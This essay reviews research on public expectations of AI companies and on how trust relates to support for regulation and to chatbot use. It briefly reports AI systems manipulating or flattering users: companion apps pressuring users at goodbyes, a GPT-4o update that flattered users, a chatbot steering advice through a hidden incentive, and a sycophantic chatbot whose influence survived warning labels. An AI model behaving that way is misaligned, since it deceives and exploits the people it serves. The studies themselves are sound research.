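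People can be right about a feed's general purpose without understanding how it works. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 21 social media users who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants had developed their own cause-and-effect theories of their feeds but struggled to connect what they did on a platform with what it showed them next. Such users might correctly predict that a chatbot company will pursue engagement but not recognize the feature it uses to do so.

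### When companies hold back

Cynics also need to account for cases in which a company passed up money, speed or freedom. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A prediction that OpenAI would withhold the full model was therefore correct only until November. Some critics thought the decision to withhold it was a publicity stunt, and it did bring a then little-known laboratory a great deal of attention.

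Anthropic probably gave up more. By its own account, it had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to do more safety testing and partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Perhaps Anthropic wasn't ready to run a popular product and later remembered the delay as restraint. Still, it would have been wrong to predict that every developer would release its best model as soon as it could.

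In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model for anyone to download, saying it needed to run more safety tests because it couldn't take the model back once it was out. It released the model less than four weeks later. This is weaker evidence of restraint, because a company loses little from a short delay and software is often late for ordinary reasons.

Companies have asked for binding rules too. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. His first statement was a poor guide to OpenAI's later lobbying, although he may have sincerely changed his mind. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed a California bill, since signed into law, that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.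 Anthropic already published such a plan, so complying would take less new work for it than for a rival that didn't, but the law also made it harder for Anthropic to stop publishing one.

Requests to slow down have a worse record. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer announced a pause, so the cynical forecast was right. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. He might have wanted everyone to stop, but also wanted to compete if they didn't.

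Some companies have so far stayed out of chatbot advertising. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. That statement leaves Google free to add them later. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, and ran an ad making fun of ads in chatbots. Altman replied that the comparison was unfair because OpenAI serves far more people for free. He has a point, since refusing ads costs less for a company with fewer free users to support.

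In *Which happens first?*, a tiny play-money prediction market on Manifold, traders gave a 70% chance that OpenAI would "significantly" expand its ads before it removed them or Anthropic added any. They gave Anthropic a 10% chance of adding ads first. OpenAI's ads are now in 89 countries, so the expansion seems to have happened, though traders could dispute whether it counts as significant.

Character.ai also gave something up when it announced that it would end open-ended roleplay for users under 18. Moore and colleagues note that the announcement followed lawsuits over harm to young users. The company may have been protecting teenagers, itself, or both. Legal liability is also an incentive for developers, one that a cynic who thought only about revenue would have missed.

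### The person who always predicts the worst

The cynics were right about only some of these cases. To find out whether people who are often right about AI companies have real insight, it helps to compare their predictions with those of someone who always predicts the worst.

Suppose companies break 70 of 100 hypothetical promises. Frank gives every promise a 100% chance of being broken. He is exactly right 70 times and as wrong as possible 30 times, so his Brier score is 30/100 = 0.30. Grace gives every promise a 70% chance of being broken and scores 0.21.

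Grace does better because she is honest about how often companies keep their word, but neither of them can tell one promise from another.

Hana pays attention to which promises would cost a company money. She gives 50 of them a 90% chance of being broken, and companies break 45 of those. She gives the other 50 a 50% chance, and companies break 25. Her score is 0.17. She is less certain than Frank about every promise, and she is the only one of the three who separates the riskier promises from the safer ones.

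Frank's score, where lower is better, always equals the share of promises that companies keep. He therefore beats someone who always predicts 50% only if companies break more than three-quarters of their promises. Yet he would look impressive in a headline about the 70 broken promises he predicted correctly.

The companion app audit allows the same comparison with real data. Someone who expected manipulation at every goodbye would score 0.69 across the six apps. Someone who predicted a 31% chance each time, which was the overall rate, would score 0.21, and someone who knew each app's own rate would score 0.17. Nobody had those rates in advance, so the last two scores are targets rather than results anyone achieved. But they show how much accuracy people can lose by always expecting manipulation, even in an industry where that suspicion seems reasonable.

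### Predicting the model instead of the company

The most careful test of ordinary people's predictions about AI is the experiment in which He and colleagues found that people overestimate how closely an AI's economic choices match human ones. In January 2025, 300 Americans faced nine problems themselves and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a user, with a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the model's average choice. These are four of the nine problems:

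| Problem | People's average choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| A guess from 0 to 100, where the closest to two-thirds of the average wins | 51 | 49 | 24 |

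To measure the error, He and colleagues compared the prediction's distance from the model's choice with its distance from the human one:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − AI choice| / (|prediction − AI choice| + |prediction − human choice|)

A score of 1 means the average prediction matched the model, and 0 means it matched the average human choice. For gifts to a stranger, the average prediction was about 17.3 away from the model and 4.4 away from the average human choice, which gives a score of 0.20. That was the best of the nine scores, and the worst was 0.08, for the guessing game.

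The measure slightly overstates participants' accuracy because it ignores direction. In the 100-token bet, participants scored 0.15 even though they expected GPT-4o to be bolder than people and it was far more cautious.

Participants who gave away more tokens also expected GPT-4o to give away more, even in a gift problem they hadn't faced themselves. People with more experience of AI were no better at predicting its choices. He and colleagues show in a theoretical model that people who expect an AI to choose as they would hand too many decisions to it, and could even be worse off when it improves, because they would start to rely on it too soon.

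In the experiment, GPT-4o answered without reasoning first and had no information about the user's preferences. A chatbot that can draw on a year of conversations with someone might do better. OpenAI also keeps changing its models, and it released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users only three months after the experiment.

People can overestimate how closely a model's choices match human ones without overestimating how well it behaves. GPT-4o, for example, was more generous to strangers with its user's tokens than participants expected. A user who delegates a decision because they assume the chatbot will do roughly what they would do is trusting it too much, whether it turns out to be more generous or more selfish than they expected.

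People can make this mistake even if they think badly of the company. The Collective Intelligence Project's surveys found that people trust chatbots more than the firms that build them. Suspecting OpenAI of wanting power also wouldn't lead someone to expect GPT-4o to cooperate only a tenth of the time. He and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought of AI companies, so we don't know whether the people who distrust developers most are any more careful about what they let the product decide.

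## Do low expectations of developers lead people to demand regulation?

Expecting AI companies to behave badly seems like a reason to want laws that restrain them, but support for those laws may also depend on trust in the officials who write and enforce them. Many people who distrust the companies distrust the government too. Someone who expects the worst of both could reasonably decide that rules would only make things worse.

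*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) offers an explanation of why such people often want rules anyway. In its economic model, some people are honest and others aren't. Anyone can start a business, but a dishonest owner's business does more harm to everyone else (by polluting, for example) than it can earn. Voters choose whether owners need an official's permission to open. Officials can't tell which owners are honest, and are no more honest than anyone else. Honest officials refuse every owner, while dishonest ones approve anyone who pays a bribe.

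Regulation can reduce harm even when officials are completely corrupt. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Suppose everyone is dishonest, and businesses earn between 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average, while each does 1.5 of harm. Without rules, everyone opens a business and the average result is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. With rules, officials make the most money by charging a bribe of 0.5, which only the half of owners who would earn more than that pay. Their businesses earn 0.75 on average, so the result for society is 0.5 × (0.75 − 1.5) = −0.375. The bribes themselves just move money from owners to officials, but they prevent more than half of the loss by keeping the other half of the businesses closed.

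Rules also shut out honest owners, who refuse to pay bribes, so a mostly honest society is better off without the rules. With these numbers, rules become worthwhile once about 37% of people are dishonest.

A simpler condition leaves out the bribes. A person supports rules if

*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the share of companies they expect to be harmful, *h* is the harm that rules would prevent if every company were harmful, and *c* is the cost of the rules, including officials' mistakes and corruption. If *h* is 10 and *c* is 4, the threshold is *p* = 0.4, so someone who expects half of companies to do harm wants rules. If worse officials raise *c* to 6, the threshold becomes 0.6 and that person changes their mind. Someone who expects 80% of companies to do harm still wants rules, even with the worse officials.

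People with low expectations of developers think misconduct is likely, but its likelihood hardly affects whether someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic wants regulation. If they think the harm from misconduct would be 25 times as great as the burden of regulation, they would want rules whenever they put the chance of misconduct above 4%. They could therefore trust nearly every company and still want rules.

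### Distrust and regulation across countries

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries using the World Values Survey, which asks whether most people can be trusted or you need to be very careful. In countries where more people said you need to be very careful, the law required more steps to open a business. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps. After adjusting for income, education and population, they also estimated about 16% more steps in countries where the share of people with no confidence in major companies was 10 percentage points higher.

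The pattern doesn't hold among poor countries. Some formerly communist countries, in particular, had little regulation despite very low trust. The researchers argue that these countries had dismantled state control too recently for their rules to match public opinion.

The number of steps measures what governments did, which may not be what people wanted. Surveys from the 1990s measure demand more directly. About 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans wanted the government to control wages, compared with fewer than half of people in Nordic and English-speaking countries. Distrust again accounted for about a third of the variation.

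Within countries, the differences between individuals are much smaller. On a ten-point scale from people providing for themselves to the government taking more responsibility, those who distrusted companies were about 0.2 points closer to the government end. That question is also more about welfare than rules for business.

The result that best fits the argument comes from a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries. People who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable to a market one. People who distrusted the government were also about 3 points more likely to say so, even though the government would do the planning.

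None of this proves that distrust causes demand for regulation. In the model, regulation also causes distrust, because people who expect to deal with corrupt officials have less reason to be honest. The researchers measured general trust in strangers, companies and officials, but didn't ask what people thought companies should aim for, so they didn't measure an expectation gap.

American opinion about AI looks consistent with their argument. CISSM (2025), a research center at the University of Maryland, reported that majorities of both parties favored five congressional proposals to regulate AI, although they were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Steven Kull, who directs the program behind the survey, said the public was wary of government regulation but "more wary" of unconstrained AI.

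However, people who distrust companies don't always support a particular regulator. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, lists an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters didn't trust tech executives to regulate themselves, but only 56% would support a federal agency to regulate AI. At least 26% of voters therefore distrusted the executives but didn't back the agency. Some of them may have doubted that the government could regulate AI well. A KPMG study cited in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) put confidence in the government's ability to do so at 49% in the United States, compared with 86% in China.

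### Two studies of trust and AI rules

A closer test is whether the people who trust AI companies least also want AI regulation most. Two large studies have produced conflicting results.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed responses from 1,099 American adults in a 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey. They measured trust in AI companies by averaging answers to three questions. One was whether respondents trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to "put safety over profits," which is close to a question about motives because it is about which aim comes first. The other two were about trust in companies generally and whether an AI's creators can control it, so a low average could reflect doubts about competence as much as doubts about aims.

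The researchers then looked at support for slowing AI development, through regulation or public campaigns, and for banning smarter-than-human AI, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI. The table shows how much support changed, in standard deviations, when each kind of trust or perceived risk was one standard deviation higher. All the estimates account for age, gender, income, politics and other characteristics.

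| | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, accounting for risk | Bans | Bans, accounting for risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Perceived risk | not included | 0.49 | not included | 0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies less were more likely to want to slow AI down. This association (−0.27) is equivalent to about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale of support. Once the researchers accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the association fell by half, and the association between trust and support for bans disappeared.

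Which estimate is better depends on why distrustful people see more danger. If they think AI is dangerous because they distrust its makers, accounting for risk hides part of the effect of distrust. If they were afraid of AI first and came to distrust its makers later, the −0.27 overstates the effect of distrust because it includes the effect of fear. A single survey can't distinguish between these two explanations.

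Trust in government predicted more support for both policies only after accounting for the other kinds of trust. This is what we would see if people who trust officials expect rules to have fewer downsides. On its own, trust in governments was associated with less support for slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), probably because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and the technology.

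Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, got a different result. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States whether they agreed that AI "requires regulation." The average answer was 5.28 out of 7. People with high confidence in technology companies scored 0.13 points higher than people with low confidence, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as more of an opportunity.

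The researchers also ran the analysis with just two groups, people who agreed and everyone else. People with high confidence in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, and chance is a less likely explanation here. If anything, people who trusted the companies were slightly more in favor of regulation.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bullock and colleagues | Lundgren and Tallberg |
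|---|---|---|
| Date | May–July 2023 | December 2025 |
| Sample | 1,099 people in the United States | 14,239 people in seven countries |
| Trust | Trust in AI companies, their priorities and their control of AI | Confidence in "technology companies" |
| Policy | Slowing AI development; banning some advanced AI | Whether AI requires regulation |
| Correlation before any adjustment | −0.41 (slowing), −0.26 (bans) | 0.04 |
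| Standard deviation of policy answers | 1.56 (slowing), 1.63 (bans) | 1.63 |

Trust and support for policy were almost unrelated in the seven countries even before any adjustment. The seven-country estimate's adjustment for perceived risk therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree, even though adjusting for perceived risk halved the association between trust and support for slowing AI in the American study. Too little variation in answers can't explain it either, because opinions about policy varied about as much in both studies.

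Careless answers may have weakened the association in the larger study. About 39% of its respondents failed a demanding attention check that required them to read to the end of a question and ignore what it seemed to ask. But the same respondents' answers about risk still predicted support.

The difference between the policy questions is probably more important. Someone who trusts OpenAI can easily agree that AI requires regulation, especially since OpenAI has asked for some, but has less reason to want to slow OpenAI down. Respondents can also imagine whatever rules they like when asked about "regulation", so it seems to have almost no downside. But if downsides were the whole explanation, trust should matter most for bans, which have the largest. In the American study, trust mattered less for bans than for slowing AI, perhaps because people who don't want anyone to build smarter-than-human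 AI don't care much which company is trying.

An experiment in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey suggests that distrust affects who people want to write the rules. Each respondent compared nine pairs of made-up proposals, which varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People who distrusted technology companies preferred government proposals more strongly than people who trusted those companies did.

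Even so, the preference for government over firms was weak. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if governments developed it instead of firms. Brazilians slightly preferred firms. If most people thought technology companies cared only about themselves, we would expect far more resistance to letting them write their own rules.

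The trust questions also differ. "Technology companies" includes firms that make phones and run online shops, and a person can like those firms and still distrust AI developers. The choice of countries may also matter, because Lundgren and Tallberg estimated one association for all seven countries, and that average could hide a negative association among Americans, who were about a seventh of the sample. Repeating the analysis with only the 2,012 Americans would test this. The effect of the two and a half years between the surveys is harder to isolate, because the questions changed too.

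Distrust of AI companies probably predicts support for restricting them better than it predicts support for regulation in general. This conclusion relies heavily on one American survey from 2023.

### When nine in ten people agree

Some AI rules are so popular that people's expectations of developers can't explain much about who supports them. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In Verasight's June survey, 89% wanted companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% wanted independent reviews before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system.

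This creates what survey researchers call a ceiling problem. Quinnipiac also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Suppose that 90% of those people supported the safety standards, as did 75% of everyone else. Overall support would be 86%, as in the poll. Support would differ by 15 points between the two groups, but large majorities of both would want the standards, so knowing how much voters trusted AI executives would do little to help a legislator predict their views on the standards.

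Real data show something similar. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that 93.4% of people who thought current regulation wasn't strict enough supported legal requirements for AI, compared with 72.9% of people who thought it was too strict. Presumably most of the latter group wanted some rules, but lighter ones.

People disagree again when pollsters ask harder questions. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do about the pace of development, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in disputes over safety, 49% chose the government, far fewer than the 89% who wanted independent reviews. Another 16% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure.

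People also differ more in how strongly they support regulation than in whether they support it. Only 55% of Verasight's respondents strongly supported disclosure of safety tests, including 47% of adults under 30 and 63% of those 65 and over. The same 1,690 people also said why they think AI companies propose rules for their own industry, so researchers could easily check whether those who suspected self-interest were more likely to support disclosure strongly.

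### Wanting good behavior without wanting a law

People can think companies should do something, doubt that they will, and still not want a law requiring it. In self-driving car studies by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants thought cars should minimize casualties but were less confident that manufacturers would program them to. When the researchers asked other participants about legal enforcement, most were reluctant.

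In one study, 376 people considered cases in which a human driver or a car's software could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as fairly moral, with a median of 70 out of 100. But their average support for requiring it by law was below the midpoint of the scale in every case. Support was highest for software that would save ten people, where the 95% confidence interval for the average was 33 to 46. People were less willing to force human drivers to make the same sacrifice.

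Another 393 people said whether the government should regulate such cases to minimize casualties. The interval was 36 to 48 in the most favorable version, in which they imagined dying alone to save ten pedestrians.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because participants wanted other people's cars to minimize casualties more than they wanted their own to. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone cooperate, as when schools require vaccinations. Here the law would apply to the participants' own cars, which would give them a small chance of being the passenger who dies. Many said they would be much less likely to buy a car under such a law.

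The public seems to give up much less under safety standards for AI developers. Quinnipiac did mention slower development as a drawback, but people who already think AI is moving too fast may not see it as one. A closer comparison would be a rule that ended free access to ChatGPT or made it refuse more of people's own requests. Support for such a rule might be well below 86%, even among people who expect very little of OpenAI.

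### From opinions to votes and laws

Telling a pollster that you support a rule takes almost no effort. To influence a government, people also have to put the rule ahead of other issues and vote or campaign for it.

Polls often measure how important people consider an issue, but not how they rank it against others. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and most also rated the economy and the environment as highly important. Since people could call everything important, the answers don't show whether anyone would choose a candidate because of AI.

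A small, determined minority can influence politicians more than a large majority that isn't paying attention. Suppose that 86% of voters support safety standards and 2% of those supporters, or 1.7% of all voters, would switch candidates over the issue. If 9% of voters oppose the standards and a fifth of them would switch, that is 1.8% of all voters. A politician who cared only about reelection would side with the opponents. None of these polls measured how many people would switch candidates, so the real balance could be very different.

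Voters who want AI rules may also have trouble telling which party to support. Fortune reports that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done "about the same" as Donald Trump on AI regulation (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Political scientist Matt Levendusky saw an opportunity for whichever party could convince the public that it had the right approach.

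In a January 2024 poll listed by Public Citizen, 76% of voters said they preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. This is weak evidence of how people would vote, because real candidates also have a party and positions on taxes and abortion, and the question included an argument for regulation without one against it.

People have taken more political action over local data centers, but not necessarily because of what they expect of AI developers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 49% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, including 31% who strongly opposed them, while 21% supported them. Fortune reported that data centers then became a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. Communities were concerned about energy costs and local effects, and someone could object to a data center's noise while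 believing that its owner has good intentions.

Federal policy has gone against what most people say they want. CISSM reported majority support for the five proposals and noted that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opposed regulating AI. In October 2026, according to Fortune, even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but Trump resisted because of competition with China. In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

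Lundgren and Tallberg argue that American policy closely resembles the combination their respondents liked least, in which rules favor innovation, companies regulate themselves and each country acts alone. They also found that people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than people with none of these. If politicians listen more to the first group, that could partly explain why the public's preference for safety has had limited effect. But this group also more strongly preferred government control to industry control, so it is an unlikely source of support for self-regulation.

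### Experiments that change what people believe

To test whether low expectations *cause* demand for regulation, researchers would have to change some people's beliefs about companies and then compare their policy views with everyone else's. The closest example is *Selfish Corporations* (Colonnelli, Gormsen and McQuade, 2024), which surveyed 6,727 American adults about big business during the COVID-19 crisis and found a widespread belief that large corporations fall short of what society expects of them. This belief resembles an expectation gap, although it is about how companies behave now.

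The researchers showed randomly chosen respondents animated videos about good or bad corporate behavior. Videos that made people more dissatisfied with big business reduced support for government bailouts of corporations, and the effect lasted at least a week.

Colonnelli and colleagues also varied the order of the survey. Simply asking people to think about corporate responsibility beforehand made them less willing to support bailouts. Pollsters who ask about AI companies' motives just before asking about regulation could influence the answers in a similar way.

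However, refusing to give a company money is different from restricting what it does. A voter who dislikes both big business and big government might oppose a bailout and a new regulator for the same reason.

Experiments about AI have changed beliefs other than expectations of developers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about campaigns using AI deceptively became more supportive of stopping AI development and use altogether. Among people who hadn't read this information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats already supported a ban. People can therefore want to restrict AI developers because of what customers do with their products.

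*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidizing AI use. The messages changed people's beliefs about AI's effects rather than about its developers' motives.

No experiment seems to have changed people's beliefs about AI developers' motives and then measured support for AI rules. One difficulty is that a story about a greedy company usually makes its product sound dangerous too. Researchers could avoid this by telling all participants about the same chatbot, with the same safety record and the same delayed launch. Half would read that the company delayed the launch out of concern for users, and half that it wanted to avoid lawsuits. If those who read about lawsuits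 wanted stricter rules than the other half, motives would affect support for rules independently of how dangerous the product seemed. The rules would need a noticeable drawback, such as a higher subscription price, because nearly everyone already supports rules that seem to have none.

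## Do low expectations of developers keep people from using AI?

National figures give little sign that many people who expect the worst of AI companies stop using their products. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though a change in the question's wording may explain some of the increase. The share with little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years, while other measures of trust and worry got worse.

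*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports even higher use. In an Elon University survey of 1,505 American adults in May 2026, 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

Oddly, Elon's survey found more people who had used a chatbot in the past week than Pew's found who used chatbots at all. The two surveys nearly agree on ChatGPT use (43% in Elon's and 44% in Pew's) but not on use of Google's Gemini (38% and 24%). Some of Elon's respondents may have counted the AI summaries above Google's search results as Gemini.

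The same thing has happened in Slovenia, where the share of internet users who use generative AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 80% in May 2026, according to the Center for Social Informatics (2026), while concern about AI's effects on work, relationships and privacy also grew.

### Are the users and the distrustful the same people?

National trends can't show whether distrustful people avoid AI. If 59% of adults lack confidence in the companies and 49% use chatbots, at least 8% must do both (59 + 49 − 100), but the true figure could be as high as 49%. Here are two imaginary countries of 100 adults that both match Pew's totals:

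| | Users among the 59 who lack confidence | Users among the other 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 8 (14%) | 41 (100%) |
| Country B | 49 (83%) | 0 (0%) |

Chatbot users in the United States could be mostly people who have confidence in AI companies or mostly people who don't. The growth in use doesn't show which, because the new users could come from either group. Pew asked about both chatbot use and confidence in the companies in the same survey, so its data could show which group most users belong to.

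Comparing age groups or parties can also mislead, because a group that expects less of AI or its developers may still use it more. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. Yet 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Democrats have less confidence in AI companies than Republicans do, but *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found that people who lean Democratic are more likely to use language models.

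This doesn't mean that distrust encourages use. Angrisani and colleagues also found that people with college degrees and analytical jobs used AI more, and these people have more reasons to use a chatbot regardless of what they think of its developer. Among people of the same age and occupation, the most distrustful could still use AI the least.

### Trust, approval and use

The largest study of individuals is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which the consulting firm KPMG produced with the University of Melbourne. The researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025).

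They fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once. In this one, four things affect how much people trust AI systems, and trust then affects whether they accept AI. The path from trust to acceptance has a coefficient of 0.43, where a larger number means a stronger link. Multiplying a factor's effect on trust by 0.43 gives its effect on acceptance *through* trust, and adding its direct effect gives the total:

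| Factor | Effect on trust | Effect on acceptance through trust | Direct effect on acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in organizations and safeguards | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The top row is the closest measure of expectations of developers. It includes confidence that technology companies, governments and others will develop and use AI in the public's best interests. But it also covers whether people think the law is adequate, and one of its questions is whether there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable with AI. That is almost a question about trust in AI, so the 0.62 is probably too high.

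A bigger limitation is that "acceptance" means approving of AI, and people can approve of AI without using it or use it every day without approving of it. KPMG reports only a simple correlation of 0.40 between use and confidence in the organizations, so differences in confidence account for about 16% of the variation in use (0.40 squared). Age and income could explain part of that correlation, because younger people and high earners use AI more and are also more trusting. More than 80% of people under 35 and of high earners use AI tools regularly, compared with less than half of people 55 and over and of low earners.

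The small effect of perceived risks may help explain why worried people keep using AI. A person who refuses to use ChatGPT gives up all its benefits but has almost no effect on OpenAI. Worried users may also see no connection between the company's aims and their own use. For example, someone who thinks OpenAI wants power might not see how asking for a soup recipe could help it gain power.

Using AI could also lead people to trust it. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 people, found more trust among frequent users and concluded that "behaviour drives trust", but a single survey can't show whether use or trust came first. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a study of 934 people, trust accounted for about 9% of the variation in how often people used AI, after adjustment for age, education and other characteristics. One of the study's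 three components of trust was linked to *less* frequent use after adjustment for the other two, so whether trust is associated with more or less use can depend on the kind of trust researchers measure.

### Following the same people

No published study seems to have recorded what people expect of AI developers and then measured how those people's use of AI changed, but several have tracked a group of people over time and measured something similar.

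*Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. People with consistently higher political trust, especially in the European Union, had more positive attitudes toward AI. But personality or upbringing could explain a lasting difference between people. It would be more informative to know whether people who *lose* trust in a developer then use its products less.

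Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, surveyed American employees in three waves. Trust based on weighing AI's benefits and drawbacks led to trust based on judgments about its reliability, which led to emotional trust. Each later kind also strengthened the one before it. Someone who starts using AI only because it seems worth the trouble might come to trust it more deeply. If so, early distrust would predict later use poorly.

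The data for a direct test of trust in AI may already exist. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* tracks both how people see AI and how they use it.

### Telling people that a chatbot has bad motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and Arizona State University tried to change people's beliefs about a mental health chatbot before they used it. They told some participants that the chatbot cared about their well-being, others that it would try to manipulate them, and a third group that it had no motives. Each participant then chatted with it for about half an hour. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 310 people took part. About half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language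 model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

The chatbot was the same whichever motive participants had heard about. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, among the 160 people who talked to the GPT-3 chatbot:

| Motive participants heard about | "The agent is trustworthy" | "You want to talk to the agent again" |
|---|---|---|
| Caring | 5.13 | 4.52 |
| None | 4.59 | 3.63 |
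| Manipulative | 3.81 | 3.48 |

Participants told that the chatbot was manipulative trusted it 0.78 points less than those told it had no motives, but their desire to talk to it again was only 0.15 points lower. With only about 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on wanting to return. Still, the results show that trust can fall further than interest in using the product. Conversations were about equally long in all three groups, although participants had a set task and so had less reason to leave early.

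Many participants didn't believe the warning. Across both chatbots, 44% of those told that theirs was manipulative agreed, compared with 88% of those told that it was caring. Believing that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them could therefore affect people more than the warning did. The GPT-3 users who decided for themselves that it was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at 2.38 and their desire to talk to it again at 1.94. But some of them may have decided this because the conversation went badly.

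With ELIZA, the stated motive made no detectable difference to either rating. The average desire to talk again was below 1.6 in every group, so people didn't want to return to a bad product even when told the intentions behind it were good.

The experiment changed participants' beliefs about the chatbot but not about its maker. They heard nothing about who had built it or what the builder wanted. A version that tested beliefs about developers would describe the company's aims, leave out the chatbot's motives, and count how many participants returned to the chatbot a week later.

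More recent experiments have used chatbots that actually behaved badly. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics to some participants, who rated its advice as more biased than other participants did (5.55 versus 4.30). At the end, everyone learned the chatbot's hidden incentive. General trust in AI fell in both groups, so one company's manipulative product could also damage the reputation of competitors' products.

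Thinking less of a chatbot doesn't necessarily protect the people who keep using it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a flattering chatbot that gave people feedback on their behavior. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

### When doing the right thing loses customers

People can also turn down a product whose maker does what they say it should. In the last of their self-driving car studies, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 393 people how likely they would be to buy a car if the law required it to minimize casualties, even if that meant harming its passengers, and how likely they would be to buy one without such a law. The median answer was 21 out of 100 with the law and 59 without it.

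A carmaker that minimized casualties, as most participants thought it should, would narrow the expectation gap, but it could lose many of its buyers.

Some participants may have been reluctant to buy because they disliked the government's involvement more than the programming, but an earlier study of 259 people suggests that this wasn't the main reason. It compared two kinds of car without mentioning a law. When participants imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. That 31-point drop is not much smaller than the 38-point drop in the study about regulation.

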